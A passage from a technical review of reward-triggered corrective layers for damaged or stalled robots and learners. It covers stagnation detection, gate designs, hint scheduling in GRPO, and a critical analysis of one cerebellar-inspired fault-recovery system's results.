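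The record calculation suggests that much of the gap could come from the usual statistics of records. The rule of three assumes a constant chance of improvement, but records become rarer even when a system samples solutions at random and isn't stuck. A run that has gone k attempts without improvement has made at least k attempts in total, so with exchangeable scores the chance of a new record in the next k/3 attempts is at most 25%. For k = 15 and 40 total attempts, it is 11%.

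For independent values, the time since the last record doesn't affect when the next one will come. *Records in a changing world* explains that whether one value is a record is independent of whether any other value is. A value's chance of being a record depends only on how many values came before it. A long wait without a record is therefore evidence of trouble only if there was reason to expect progress.

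Stopping early can still be worthwhile. Lin and colleagues used the stored runs to simulate abandoning a stagnant run and using the remaining attempts for new runs. With the same total of 50 attempts, the best score on a packing problem rose by 18.9 points on average. On a second problem the gain was 16.9 points, but the uncertainty range included zero. The best horizon varied from 2 to 22 attempts, even between setups for the same problem, so a value that works in one system may be wrong for another.

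### Giving hints when learning stalls

Some methods for training language models give the model help when it stops improving. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the differences in score. If every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, give the model hints only after a period of unaided learning. Many early failures have simple causes, such as an answer in the wrong format, and the model soon overcomes them without help. After this period, if all eight attempts at a problem fail, the system tries increasingly specific hints until the model succeeds. It then replaces one failed attempt with the successful one. In one training run, this happened for 17.4% of samples.

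The paper describes the start of hinting as a response to a plateau in the number of newly solved problems. The published algorithm uses a fixed point instead, after 15% of training. The choice of starting point seems to matter:

| Share of training before hints | Average score on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 46.2% |
| 5% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 50.0% |
| 15% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 49.5% |
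| 100% (no hints) | 45.2% |

Waiting until at least 10% of training had passed before giving hints did better than giving them immediately. However, about four fifths of the gap between the 0% and 15% delays comes from two competition papers with 30 problems each, on which the delayed version solved eight more problems in total. The differences between delays of 10% and 40% are too small to show which is best. A smaller model also did better with the delay, scoring 41.5% against 38.7% without it, which makes a real benefit more likely.

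Later methods rely less on a delay. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare two triggers. The slower one gives a stronger hint if the success rate on a problem was too low in the previous epoch. The faster one does so as soon as every attempt in a group fails. It requires extra attempts, but they found that training typically recovered sooner and the final model was better. The faster trigger sometimes gives a stronger hint unnecessarily. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, all eight attempts will still fail about 10% of the time. An unnecessary hint probably does little harm, so a quick trigger is easier to justify here than on a robot.

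*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed trigger with reviews spaced a set number of training steps apart. In each review, a second language model examines the student's recent attempts and decides which hints to add, change or withdraw. Before using a new strategy for a whole class of tasks, the system compares it on held-out tasks with the current strategy and with no help. Without this check, success on simulated household tasks fell by 14.1 points. A fixed set of strategies did 8.1 points worse than training with no help. A comparison on held-out tasks is needed to tell whether the available correction would help, because a stagnation alarm shows only that progress has stopped.

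*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar approach for deployed agents, in which the system intervenes when an agent's score has not improved by more than a set amount over several attempts. The system first sends the agent a message suggesting a different strategy. If that fails, it restarts the agent with a summary of its progress.

### How long to wait

The horizon H must be long enough for a real improvement to show up in the average. An EMA needs about 2.3/ρ steps to cover 90% of a change, which is roughly 22 steps for ρ = 0.1 and 230 for ρ = 0.01. A horizon of 100 steps is therefore reasonable for ρ = 0.1 but too short for ρ = 0.01. As a starting point, H should be several times 1/ρ, so if ρ is halved, H should roughly double.

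In the language-model training runs behind *What Broke & Why*, reward improved 50 to 100 steps after performance on held-out tasks did, so ten steps of flat reward were almost no evidence of stagnation. The guide recommends measuring this lag in each system by finding the shift that best lines up the two curves, and checking whether attempts at the same problem still get different scores. If the scores differ, the flat reward may only be lagging, but if they are all the same, learning has probably stopped.

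Noise sets another lower limit on how long the corrective layer should wait before acting. Suppose progress rises by an average of c per step, plus random variation with standard deviation σ per step that accumulates as in a random walk. After a long enough run, a healthy agent has about a 15% chance of being at least (σ/c)² steps past its last record, and about a 1% chance of being at least four times that many steps past it. If c is 0.01 and σ is 0.05, these waits are 25 and 100 steps. Halving the average rate of progress makes them four times as long.

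The length of the task limits how long the horizon can be. A 100-step horizon is useless in a 50-step task, and a horizon that ends just before the task does leaves no time for a correction. Deng and colleagues illustrate their trigger with episodes of 42 and 95 steps, in which an eight-step horizon leaves time for recovery. But they use the same expected gain of 0.005 for every task. That is about a fifth of the average rate needed to finish in 42 steps and about half the rate needed to finish in 95, so the trigger is stricter on slower tasks.

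Sheng and colleagues instead set a time limit for each task from the base policy's successful episodes. They take the time by which 75% of those episodes had finished and add 20%, with a minimum of 100 steps. This gave limits of 148 to 183 steps on their four tasks, and their stall monitor can fire only after the limit has passed.

A designer can set H similarly, by measuring the longest pause in progress in each successful recording and choosing a horizon that only 5% of those pauses exceed. This allows for normal pauses, such as the time an arm needs to adjust its grip. If the resulting H leaves too little time for a correction, the designer would need a better measure of progress, because a shorter horizon would interrupt episodes that were going to succeed.

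## From alarm to action: hard gates, soft gates and switching off

An alarm is binary, but the corrective layer needs a value of g at every step. The rule that sets g should limit the harm from false alarms without holding back a correction the robot needs. It also has to lower g again at the right time, which is harder.

The examples below use the same robot as before, with ρ set to 0.1. It earns an average of 5 points a step with a standard deviation of 1, and its rewards are independent. The drop threshold is 0.69, so the alarm level is 4.31. The maximum of g is 1.

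### Switches

The simplest gate is a switch:

g = 1 if the EMA is below 4.31, and 0 otherwise

A hard gate reacts immediately, but it switches on and off repeatedly when the EMA stays near the alarm level. Suppose a fault lowers the mean reward to exactly 4.31 and the correction makes no difference. The EMA then crosses the alarm level about every 7 steps, and each crossing changes the motor commands by the full correction. On a real robot, such jumps could wear out the motors or upset its balance.

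Hysteresis reduces flicker by using different levels for opening and closing the gate. For example, the gate could open when the EMA falls below 4.31 and close only when it rises above 4.77, which is one standard deviation below the healthy mean. Between the two levels, the gate stays in its current state. Small fluctuations then have no effect, but false activations last longer, because a healthy robot's EMA takes about 11 steps to climb from 4.31 back to 4.77.

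A minimum on-time keeps the gate open for a set number of steps after each alarm, which gives a slow correction time to work. It also means that each false alarm causes more unnecessary correction. With a minimum of 100 steps and a false alarm about every 1,700 steps, a healthy robot would spend about 6% of its time under correction, compared with 0.1% with the plain switch.

### Soft gates

A soft gate opens gradually as the shortfall grows. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

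g = 1 / (1 + exp((EMA − 4.31) / T))

T, the temperature, sets how gradual the change is. A very small T gives almost the same result as a switch.

| T | g for a healthy EMA (5.00) | g at the alarm level (4.31) | g after a one-point fault (4.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A sigmoid never reaches zero, so a high temperature leaves some correction on all the time. At T = 0.50, a healthy robot gets a fifth of the correction and a damaged one gets only two thirds.

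Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use both a threshold gate and a sigmoid gate. Their agent learns partly from imagined futures, and the gate controls how much of each imagined future counts in learning. The gate doesn't act on a robot, so their results provide little evidence about corrective layers. However, they multiply the gate values along each imagined path and observe that several moderate values together can shrink the product a lot. For example, three values of 0.5 leave 12.5%. A corrective layer that multiplies a soft gate by other factors has the same problem.

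### A gate with memory

Jayasinghe and colleagues use a rule in which g depends on its own previous value:

new g = g + κ × alarm − λ × g

The alarm is 1 while the EMA is below the alarm level and 0 otherwise. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how fast the gate opens, and λ (lambda) sets how fast it closes. This λ is separate from the smoothing factor, which statisticians also write as λ.

During an alarm, g rises until the gain κ equals the loss λg, so its ceiling is κ/λ. Starting from zero, after t steps of continuous alarm it reaches

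g = (κ/λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ)

After the alarm stops, g is multiplied by 1 − λ at each step, so after t steps it is (1 − λ)ᵗ times its starting value. It falls to about 37% of that value after 1/λ steps, which is the time constant.

With κ = λ = 0.05, the ceiling is 1. The gate is half open after 14 steps and 90% open after 45, and it closes at the same pace. A two-step false alarm opens it only to about 0.10. When a fault is real, the gate's opening time adds to the EMA's detection delay.

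The rule is itself an exponential moving average. Rearranging it gives

new g = (1 − λ) × g + λ × (κ/λ) × alarm

which is an EMA of the alarm, multiplied by the ceiling. In the long run, the average of g is therefore the ceiling times the share of time that the alarm is on. With a good fixed baseline, that share is about 0.1% for a healthy robot. But the published rule compares the EMA with the best average so far, which by the earlier estimate raises the share to 59% after 19,000 steps. A gate with a ceiling of 1 would then be more than half open on average with nothing wrong.

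Jayasinghe and colleagues also cap g at a maximum, so the system has to clip g if κ/λ is above that maximum, and the gate never opens fully if κ/λ is below it. They list no values for κ or λ, so we can't calculate how quickly their gate opened. Their implementation also includes a step that the equation leaves out. An alarm from either the drop test or the stagnation test moves the layer's confidence, learning rates, gain and error weights towards preset targets, and all of these drift back when there is no alarm.

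#### Limits on the correction

The fuller version of their action equation has two extra factors:

executed action = base action + g × confidence × gain × correction

Confidence changes slowly in response to sustained poor performance. It starts at 0.40 and can't exceed 0.70. The standard gain is 0.35, and the system can at most double it. Even with g = 1, the layer applies at most 49% of its proposed correction, and at most about 25% at the standard gain.

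The system also clips the correction to each motor at 0.15, on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1. More generally, Jayasinghe and colleagues show that, whatever the fault, the correction can never exceed the maximum of g times the maximum size of the layer's weights times the maximum size of its inputs. This limits only the size of the correction, so a small one at the wrong moment can still topple a balancing robot. They claim no formal guarantee of stability.

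A further check blocks corrections that oppose the base policy. It multiplies the correction and the base command for each motor, adds up the products, and drops the whole correction if the total is negative. Suppose the base commands for two motors are 0.5 and 0.2. A correction of −0.1 and +0.1 gives a total of −0.03, so the check blocks it. A correction of +0.1 and −0.1 gives +0.03 and passes, although it opposes the second motor's base command.

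The check suits weak motors, which need a stronger push in the same direction. Motors that push too hard need the opposite correction, and the check would block most of it. Still, removing the check made recovery worse for many of the faults tested.

Jayasinghe and colleagues describe a separate soft gate for healthy robots. It stays near zero while the EMA is close to the nominal baseline and rises smoothly if performance stays low. They give no formula, and either a sigmoid or the gate with memory would fit their description.

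### When the correction closes its own gate

Because the correction also affects the reward, all these gates can close while the fault is still there.

Suppose a fault costs 2.0 points a step and the full correction recovers 1.8, in proportion to g. The mean reward is 3.0 with the gate closed and 4.8 with it fully open. As the gate opens, the EMA rises above 4.31 and the alarm stops. The gate closes, the EMA falls back below 4.31, and the alarm returns. The reward ends up hovering near the alarm level, where

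3.0 + 1.8 × g = 4.31

so the average gate is about 0.73. The robot keeps losing about 0.69 points a step, although an open gate would cut the loss to 0.20.

If full correction can lift the reward past the alarm level, the average gate is (fault cost − δ) / (recovery at full correction), and the remaining loss is about δ, however good the corrector is. With a corrector that recovers only 1.2 points, the gate stays open all the time and the loss is 0.80. Replacing it with a perfect one, which recovers all 2.0 points, reduces the loss only to 0.69.

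Noise makes this slightly worse for a slow gate with memory. The alarm has to be on most of the time to hold g near the required value, so the EMA has to settle a little below the alarm level. In the example, the gate then averages 0.67 and the loss is 0.79.

The designs differ a lot in how much they lose. These figures are for the same fault and ignore noise.

| Gate | Average g | Loss per step |
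|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with T = 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Plain switch, or gate with memory and a ceiling of 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Hysteresis, closing at 4.77 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Switch with a 100-step minimum on-time | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Hysteresis, closing at 4.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last design does best because a repaired robot can reach 4.90 and a damaged one can't, even with full correction. The gate should therefore close only when the motors have recovered, but telling a mean reward of 4.8 from one of 5.0 takes a lot of data. At a mean of 4.8, the EMA is above 4.90 about a third of the time by chance. A plain average of 900 independent rewards would separate the two levels reliably, but with the earlier correlation of φ = 0.9, it would take about 17,000 rewards.

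A high closing level can also keep the gate open permanently. If the leftover correction lowers a repaired robot's reward by 0.3 points a step, the reward stays at 4.7, below a closing level of 4.90. If the correction makes up for the whole fault, no closing level works.

A more direct test is to close the gate briefly and measure how the base policy does alone. Ten independent rewards are enough to tell a mean of 3.0 from one of 5.0. If the test loses 1.8 points on each of 10 steps and runs once every 1,000 steps, it lowers the average reward by about 0.02 points per step. If the rewards are autocorrelated with φ = 0.9, the test would need about 190 steps, so the system should run it less often. The test is a bad idea if the robot might fall without the correction.

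For permanent faults, Jayasinghe and colleagues propose transferring the correction to a fixed add-on, which keeps working after the adaptive layer switches off. They treat a persistently large correction as the sign that a transfer is needed. But their measure of the correction's size includes g, so it also shrinks whenever the gate closes.

### Pauses, overrides and second attempts

Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, combines several timing rules in a small simulation. It consists of a network of connected units whose activity changes under random noise, with no task and no reward. In place of low reward, the trigger is "stress", an EMA of a score that rises when the activity slows down without forming a stable pattern. An open gate allows the connections in the network to change. It works as follows:

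1. The gate opens when stress rises above an upper level, provided the gate is armed.
2. It stays open for a fixed period. A refractory period follows, during which it can't normally open again.
3. The gate re-arms only after stress has fallen below a lower level.
4. If stress stays high for a long time without improving, an override opens the gate even if it isn't armed.
5. If stress hasn't fallen enough soon after the gate opens, the gate closes early. After a pause, the system tries a shorter opening, up to a set number of times.

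The override prevents a deadlock. After a failed attempt, stress may never reach the lower level, and without the override the gate would stay shut when the network needed it open. Changing the connections also adds to stress, so opening the gate is worthwhile only if it reduces stress by more than the changes add.

In the simulation, stress rose and fell in repeated cycles, and the connections changed in short bursts separated by stable periods. Ran compared this with a network whose connections could always change. Its stress stayed within bounds too, but its connections drifted continuously. The experiment shows that the rules produce separate episodes of change, but it had no task to score, so it can't show whether they improve anything.

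Closing early and trying again would be useful in a corrective layer, since a correction that doesn't help should not continue. The refractory period is less suitable because a robot loses its correction as soon as the gate closes, while Ran's network keeps its new connections. With the two-point fault above, 100 steps of correction followed by a 50-step pause would leave an average loss of 0.80, which is higher than with the plain switch.

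### Testing the corrector before it acts

Even a well-timed gate does harm if the corrector is poor. *SHORE* (Shi and Fey, 2026) therefore requires the corrector to pass a test before it has any influence. The agent learns to pack boxes into a bin, and the corrector is a network that predicts whether the stack will hold after each possible placement. The test uses placements kept out of the corrector's main training data. Given one placement that collapsed and one that held, the corrector must rate the collapsed one as less stable at least 80% of the time. The test requires at least 50 collapses. After the corrector passes, its weight rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps.

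The test checks whether the helper ranks placements correctly but, as Shi and Fey point out, not whether its probabilities are accurate. A helper that rated a 99% safe placement at 60% and a 95% safe one at 30% could pass. But the agent multiplies each placement's value by the helper's probability, so it would treat the second placement as about half as valuable as the first when the real difference is small.

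The test's contribution is hard to measure because Shi and Fey kept it in every version that used the helper. Passing it also seems only loosely related to the final result. In one comparison, a helper trained only on the outcomes of real placements ranked 77% of pairs correctly, below the required level. The agent using it still filled 73.4% of the bin, the same as an agent whose helper ranked 85% correctly. The result with the first helper comes from a single training run, so the match may be partly luck.

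A performance-triggered gate could include a similar check. While the gate is closed, the layer can calculate corrections without applying them, and the system can test any predictions behind them, such as where the joints will be at the next step. But the system must apply a correction to learn whether it would raise the reward. The check should continue after the gate first opens. In Shi and Fey's system, the helper keeps its influence permanently, which would be risky on a robot that may later develop a different fault.

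### When the base policy is still learning

If the base policy is still learning, the gate also affects what it learns. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make an action more likely when it leads to better results than expected. When a corrective layer replaces the action, the results come from an action the policy didn't choose, so giving the policy credit for them biases the update.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, study this problem in simulated walking robots. A recovery controller takes over when the robot's height or tilt leaves a safe range and tries to bring the robot back upright. They prove that an update is unbiased if it leaves out the recovery actions:

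gradient = average of (sum of ∇ log π(action) over the steps where the policy acted) × return

Here π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(action) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes that action more likely. Rewards earned during recovery still count in the return. The proof assumes that the current state alone determines whether the corrective layer acts. A reward gate also depends on past rewards, so the state would have to include the EMA and g.

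Leaving out these steps stops the policy from learning in the situations where it most needs to improve. If the switch in the earlier example replaced the whole action, it would leave the policy only 27% of the steps to learn from. In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments, the unbiased update on its own did worse than the biased one. It earned 1,982 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,884, and 222 on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with 1,364.

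Training the policy to imitate the recovery controller makes up for the missing signal. A hard gate limits this imitation to recoveries that succeeded. It was compared with a soft gate, which weights each recovery action by how much the estimated value of the robot's situation changed.

| Robot | Reward, hard gate | Reward, soft gate | Falls in training, hard gate | Falls in training, soft gate |
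|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,855 | 2,645 | 15 | 1,215 |
| Ant | 2,698 | 663 | 866 | 11,745 |
| Go1 | 5,509 | 4,142 | 830 | 2,044 |

The hard gate did better on every measure, but this is weak evidence for hard gates on actions, because both gates control a learning signal and the recovery controller takes over in the same way with either. The hard gate also uses the actual outcome, while the soft gate uses an estimate. The soft gate can be negative, which pushes the policy away from the recovery controller's actions. The hard gate's advantage may come from using real outcomes and have little to do with switching sharply.

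Ant had the least reliable recovery controller, which succeeded in 70% to 91% of replayed attempts, compared with at least 97% on the other robots. Methods without the hard gate tended to get stuck in a cycle where the policy entered unsafe states, recovery failed, and the policy never learned to avoid those states.

A learning policy can also come to depend on the corrective layer. Daneshmand and colleagues checked for this by switching off recovery after training. On Ant, the policy trained with the hard gate still earned a reward of 3,124, compared with 1,215 for the next-best version. On Go1, the recovery controller was still in charge about 5% of the time at the end of training, and the reward fell when recovery was switched off. Any policy trained behind a gate should get the same test, because a policy that has learned little can still earn a high reward while the gate is working.

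A correction that only adds to the base action causes less trouble because the policy's choice still affects the result. The designer can therefore treat the correction as part of the environment and give the policy credit for the action it proposed, although the policy may still come to depend on the correction.

Some algorithms can learn directly from the corrected actions. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses SAC, which learns the value of the action carried out, even if the agent didn't choose it. A language model writes simple controllers that add corrections to the agent's actions. On MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, SAC alone learned to stay still and save fuel. After 3,000 steps of correction, the agent could climb the hill without help.

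Ma and colleagues also varied the length of the intervention from 1,000 to 10,000 steps and found that a moderate length worked best. With a short intervention, the corrected steps made up too little of the data to have much effect. A long intervention kept the agent from exploring better actions of its own once it had become good enough. A gate on a learning policy therefore needs a limit on how long it stays open, even if the correction is still raising the reward.

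## A complete system tested on simulated robots

Jayasinghe and colleagues built and tested a complete reward-triggered corrective layer, the fullest published example of the design. They released the work in February 2026 and later presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their experiments are good evidence that the corrector works on simulated robots, but much weaker evidence that the reward trigger adds anything to it.

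### The corrector and its settings

The corrector is loosely based on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that fine-tunes movement. On HalfCheetah, its inputs are the positions and speeds of the six joints, along with the joint accelerations of a healthy robot at the same phase of the stride. It turns these 18 numbers into 2,500 fixed random features, filters them to emphasize recent changes, and adds them up with learned weights to get a correction for each motor.

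The weights learn from joint-tracking error, which combines position and speed errors relative to the healthy recording. One set of weights learns 25 times as fast as the other but gradually forgets, so it handles passing disturbances. The slow set keeps what it learns. Learning begins at step 200 and pauses whenever the tracking error is small.

Reward plays no part in that learning rule. It only regulates how fast the weights learn and how strongly the correction applies. The settings are:

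- a smoothing factor of ρ = 0.1 over a 50-step window
- a performance check every 20 steps
- an alarm when the average falls 0.30 below its historical maximum
- an alarm after 100 steps without improvement

An alarm can at most halve or double the learning rates and the gain. Jayasinghe and colleagues say it moves them towards "conservative" values but list only the permitted ranges, so it isn't clear how much an alarm strengthens the correction, or whether it always does.

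### What a drop of 0.30 means

The paper gives no unit or normalization for the 0.30, and the choice matters a lot. According to the simulator's documentation page, Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the reward for each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. With six motors and commands between −1 and 1, this penalty is at most 0.6, so the reward is close to the speed in meters per second. The frozen policy's return of about 12,000 over 1,000 steps with raised friction therefore averages about 12 points a step.

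Suppose a healthy robot also earns 12 points. If the 0.30 is in raw points, a loss of 2.5% sets off the alarm. If it is a fraction of the historical maximum, the alarm goes off only after a loss of 30%, or 3.6 points.

The first reading would cause many false alarms. The earlier estimate for independent rewards puts the highest EMA in 1,000 healthy steps about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the EMA's standard deviation is more than about 0.13 points, a threshold of 0.30 puts the alarm level above the healthy average, and the trigger is on more than half the time without any fault. A running robot's EMA probably varies by more than that. The second reading avoids this problem, but the drop test would then miss a fault that reduces the reward by a quarter.

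Jayasinghe and colleagues adjusted the learning rates, gain and confidence for Ant and Humanoid, but apparently did not change the 0.30. Keeping the same value would be easier to justify if they had normalized the reward, since the robots receive different amounts.

It is also unclear whether the historical maximum resets with each episode. In most of the experiments, the fault seems to have been present from the start of the episode, so a maximum that resets would reflect only the damaged robot's best performance so far. The drop test would then have no healthy level to compare with, and most alarms would come from ordinary variation or the stagnation clock. The test works as intended only if the maximum carries over from healthy running.

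### Faults and comparisons

Jayasinghe and colleagues trained the base policies on healthy robots with SAC and then froze them. They introduced three families of fault:

- **Actuator faults** scaled the motor commands to between 40% and 90%, or added a constant offset to them.
- **Dynamic faults** multiplied body mass by 1.2 to 1.6 or joint damping by 1.2 to 2.2.
- **Friction faults** multiplied friction by between 0.1 and 2.0, from slippery to very grippy.

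For each condition they ran 10 random seeds with 3 episodes each. None of the controllers received a fault label during these runs.

Some of the comparison methods were trained on faults. Robust SAC is a single policy trained with a random fault in 80% of its episodes. SAC+OSI has a second network that estimates the type and severity of the fault from recent movement and passes the estimate to the policy. Another method adds a fixed correction, trained in advance on faulty robots. The last two, CMAC and online LMS, learn their corrections during the run, as the full system does, but without regulation by reward.

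The table shows average returns at one moderate severity per family, plus or minus one standard deviation across the 30 episodes.

| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | Full system | Gain | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak motors | 3,612 ± 594 | 7,239 ± 2,159 | 100% | SAC+OSI, 7,548 ± 250 |
| HalfCheetah, damping | 5,093 ± 1,165 | 7,502 ± 1,281 | 47% | SAC+OSI, 8,810 ± 251 |
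| HalfCheetah, friction | 11,958 ± 4,085 | 19,517 ± 3,834 | 63% | Fixed correction, 12,977 ± 1,573 |
| Ant, weak motors | 4,542 ± 907 | 5,622 ± 1,137 | 24% | CMAC, 5,324 ± 2,403 |
| Ant, damping | 3,816 ± 1,909 | 4,728 ± 1,447 | 24% | Fixed correction, 4,918 ± 1,734 |
| Ant, friction | 3,796 ± 1,397 | 4,551 ± 2,132 | 20% | CMAC, 4,985 ± 2,019 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 ± 4,702 | 13,981 ± 5,624 | 71% | Robust SAC, 11,620 ± 6,410 |
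| Humanoid, damping | 10,108 ± 5,556 | 15,282 ± 5,979 | 51% | Robust SAC, 12,597 ± 5,633 |
| Humanoid, friction | 11,099 ± 4,909 | 19,825 ± 7,932 | 79% | Robust SAC, 14,694 ± 2,728 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 66% on HalfCheetah and 53% on Humanoid. The 66% matches the rise in average return over the three HalfCheetah faults, although the largest single gain in the table is 100%. The same calculation for Humanoid gives 67%, and no single Humanoid fault gives 53%. The 53% may be left over from an earlier version.

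Episodes that share a seed may resemble each other, so a cautious reader might count 10 independent results per condition instead of 30. On that count, the HalfCheetah gains are still more than four times their standard error (the typical chance error in the difference), and the Humanoid gains are two to three times theirs. The Ant gains are less convincing, at 2.3 standard errors for weak motors, 1.2 for damping and less than one for friction.

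SAC+OSI beat the full system on two HalfCheetah faults and was far more consistent, with a spread of about 250 points. It had trained on those kinds of fault at the severities used in the test. In the other seven rows, it did worse than the frozen policy. The full system was first or second in every row, which is a good reason to use it when the kind of fault isn't known in advance.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also tested a fault that began partway through a run and was outside the range used in training. Robust SAC and SAC+OSI failed, while the full system recovered much of its normal performance.

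The result tables don't include healthy returns, so readers can't tell how much of the loss the correction recovered. HalfCheetah's result with raised friction is especially puzzling because it implies a speed of at least 19.5 meters per second, compared with about 12 for the frozen policy. The correction may be making the robot faster than it ever was when healthy, which would push a best-so-far reference too high.

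The system also helped a simulated arm reach for a target when its motors were moderately weak. But in that test, task progress and success signals set the strength of the correction, not a moving average of reward, so the result is little evidence about reward triggers.

### Healthy robots and severe faults

A healthy HalfCheetah's return changed by less than 0.5%, as it should if the gate works, but the corrector would probably have done little even without the gate. A healthy robot stays close to the healthy recording, so the tracking error is small and the weights hardly change. Measuring the gate's contribution would require holding it open on a healthy robot and comparing the returns.

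It is unclear whether the fault experiments used the same gate, because the healthy test used the separate soft gate, which Jayasinghe and colleagues call "diagnostic".

One recorded example shows the soft gate opening and closing. The correction stays near zero until a constant offset appears in the motor commands. It grows after performance has been poor for a while, and the robot partly recovers. When the offset is removed, the correction fades and the reward returns to normal. This is encouraging, but it is an easy case for closing the gate because the fault is gone. The plot shows an average of "episodic reward", so it doesn't give the detection delay in steps.

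HalfCheetah did better with correction at every fault severity, but the more complex robots, Ant and Humanoid, did worse with it under some severe faults. On Ant, the gains turned to losses at some of the most severe levels of damping and friction. Jayasinghe and colleagues had also limited Humanoid's motor and damping faults to the hips, knees and ankles, because faults in every joint made the robot collapse almost immediately under any controller.

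They attribute the failures to a loss of balance and coordination across the whole body, which corrections to individual joints can't repair. A reward trigger is poorly suited to limiting the damage, because a correction that lowers the reward pushes the EMA further below the reference and keeps the alarm on. The system needs another rule for withdrawing corrections that aren't working.

### How much the reward trigger contributed

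The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. On HalfCheetah, Jayasinghe and colleagues kept the corrector but removed the regulation by reward.

| Fault | Without reward regulation | Full system | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motors | 5,843 ± 1,031 | 7,239 ± 2,159 | 62% |
| Damping | 7,116 ± 1,603 | 7,502 ± 1,281 | 84% |
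| Friction | 18,973 ± 4,054 | 19,517 ± 3,834 | 93% |

Most of the improvement over the frozen policy came from the corrector alone. For weak motors, reward regulation added 1,396 points, which is 3.2 standard errors if all 30 episodes are independent and 1.8 if only the 10 seeds are. This effect is probably real. The differences for the other two faults are about one standard error or less, even if all 30 episodes are treated as independent.

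Jayasinghe and colleagues removed five parts of the system one at a time. Removing the regulation caused the largest loss under all three faults, though the margins were tiny for damping and friction. With raised friction, the version without separate fast and slow weights scored 19,567, slightly more than the full system, so the paper's conclusion that removing any part reduces performance isn't quite right.

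Even the improvement with weak motors may have little to do with timing. With the gate fully open, only 14% of the correction reaches the motors at the starting confidence and gain, but up to 49% does once both have risen. If the version without regulation stayed at its starting values, the full system may have performed better simply because it corrected more strongly. A fair test of the trigger would compare it with a constant correction of the same average strength.

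Another experiment suggests that a constant correction can do very well. After the corrector had settled, Jayasinghe and colleagues recorded its features and corrections and fitted a fixed linear formula to them. They then switched off the adaptive layer and ran the robot with the formula alone. The formula matched or beat the adaptive system on the fault it was fitted to. They needed a separate formula for each fault and severity, because fitting several together was unstable. A correction for a fault that never goes away therefore doesn't need a trigger once it has been learned. A trigger is useful when faults come and go, and the single recorded example is the only experiment with such faults.

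#### The sensitivity sweeps

Jayasinghe and colleagues also varied the trigger settings one at a time on HalfCheetah with weak motors. They tried smoothing factors from 0.05 to 0.30, drop thresholds of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and stagnation horizons of 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps. As with ρ, changing the threshold or horizon shifted the results moderately, and no setting was best at every severity.

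This result is weak evidence that the trigger is robust, because the choice of threshold could hardly have affected it. At moderate severity, weak motors cut the reward to about 3.6 points a step. If a healthy robot earns 12 and the thresholds are in raw points, a noise-free EMA crosses all four on the first step after the fault. If they are fractions of the maximum, it crosses them after 4 to 12 steps. The system checks only every 20 steps, so in either case all four thresholds would often trigger the layer at the same check. A small or intermittent fault would be a much harder test.

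The sweeps also don't show the drawback of a low threshold, because every robot in the test is broken. Jayasinghe and colleagues report neither the false-activation rate nor the detection delay. They didn't test faults that develop gradually, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

### Later work

A later cerebellar-inspired controller fills some of these gaps. Its tests introduce a fault at step 500 of a 5,000-step run and count the steps until the smoothed reward has regained half of what it lost. With 15% extra mass on Go1, a four-legged robot, recovery took 168 steps, compared with 1,950 for the frozen policy. But the extra mass did little harm, since the frozen policy's average reward after the fault was about the same as normal. Reducing the motors to 76% strength did more harm, cutting the frozen policy's reward to 44% of normal. The correction raised it to 66%, but took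 3,962 steps to regain half the loss.

In the extra-mass test, removing the check that blocks corrections opposing the base policy lengthened recovery from 168 to 3,367 steps, while removing the adaptive gain lengthened it only to 174. So the direction of the correction mattered far more than adjustments to its strength. The controller also ran on a real robot arm and a small wheeled vehicle, where it cut recovery time by 19.5%.

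Two other papers address what happens when corrections are switched off and on or accumulate. *GRAFT* (2026), which adapts a frozen policy's lower-body movements to the terrain, tests switching the adapter off and on again during one continuous simulation. It says that none of the earlier systems it discusses, including a cerebellar-inspired one, reports such a test. In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026), the controller keeps a new correction only if the robot recovers from the new disturbance and still succeeds where it succeeded before.

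A gate can also work without reward. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use a gate based on the temperature, current and supply voltage of a robot arm's motors. While all the readings are in their normal ranges, the gate is exactly zero and the base action passes through unchanged. Outside those ranges, the gate opens smoothly. This kind of gate can act before any reward is lost and has no drifting baseline to maintain, but it responds only to faults that push the motor readings out of their normal ranges, which a slippery floor may not do.

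In simulations where the motors weakened differently from what was assumed in training, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 31.8%. A fixed formula based on the same assumptions reached 30.6%, so the learned correction added only a little. On a real arm with hot motors, the success rate improved by 10% to 15%.

Some corrections did harm even though the readings justified opening the gate. When Sagar and Senanayake simulated low voltage in a stacking task, the correction cut one policy's success rate from 11% to 1%.

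## What a wrong activation costs

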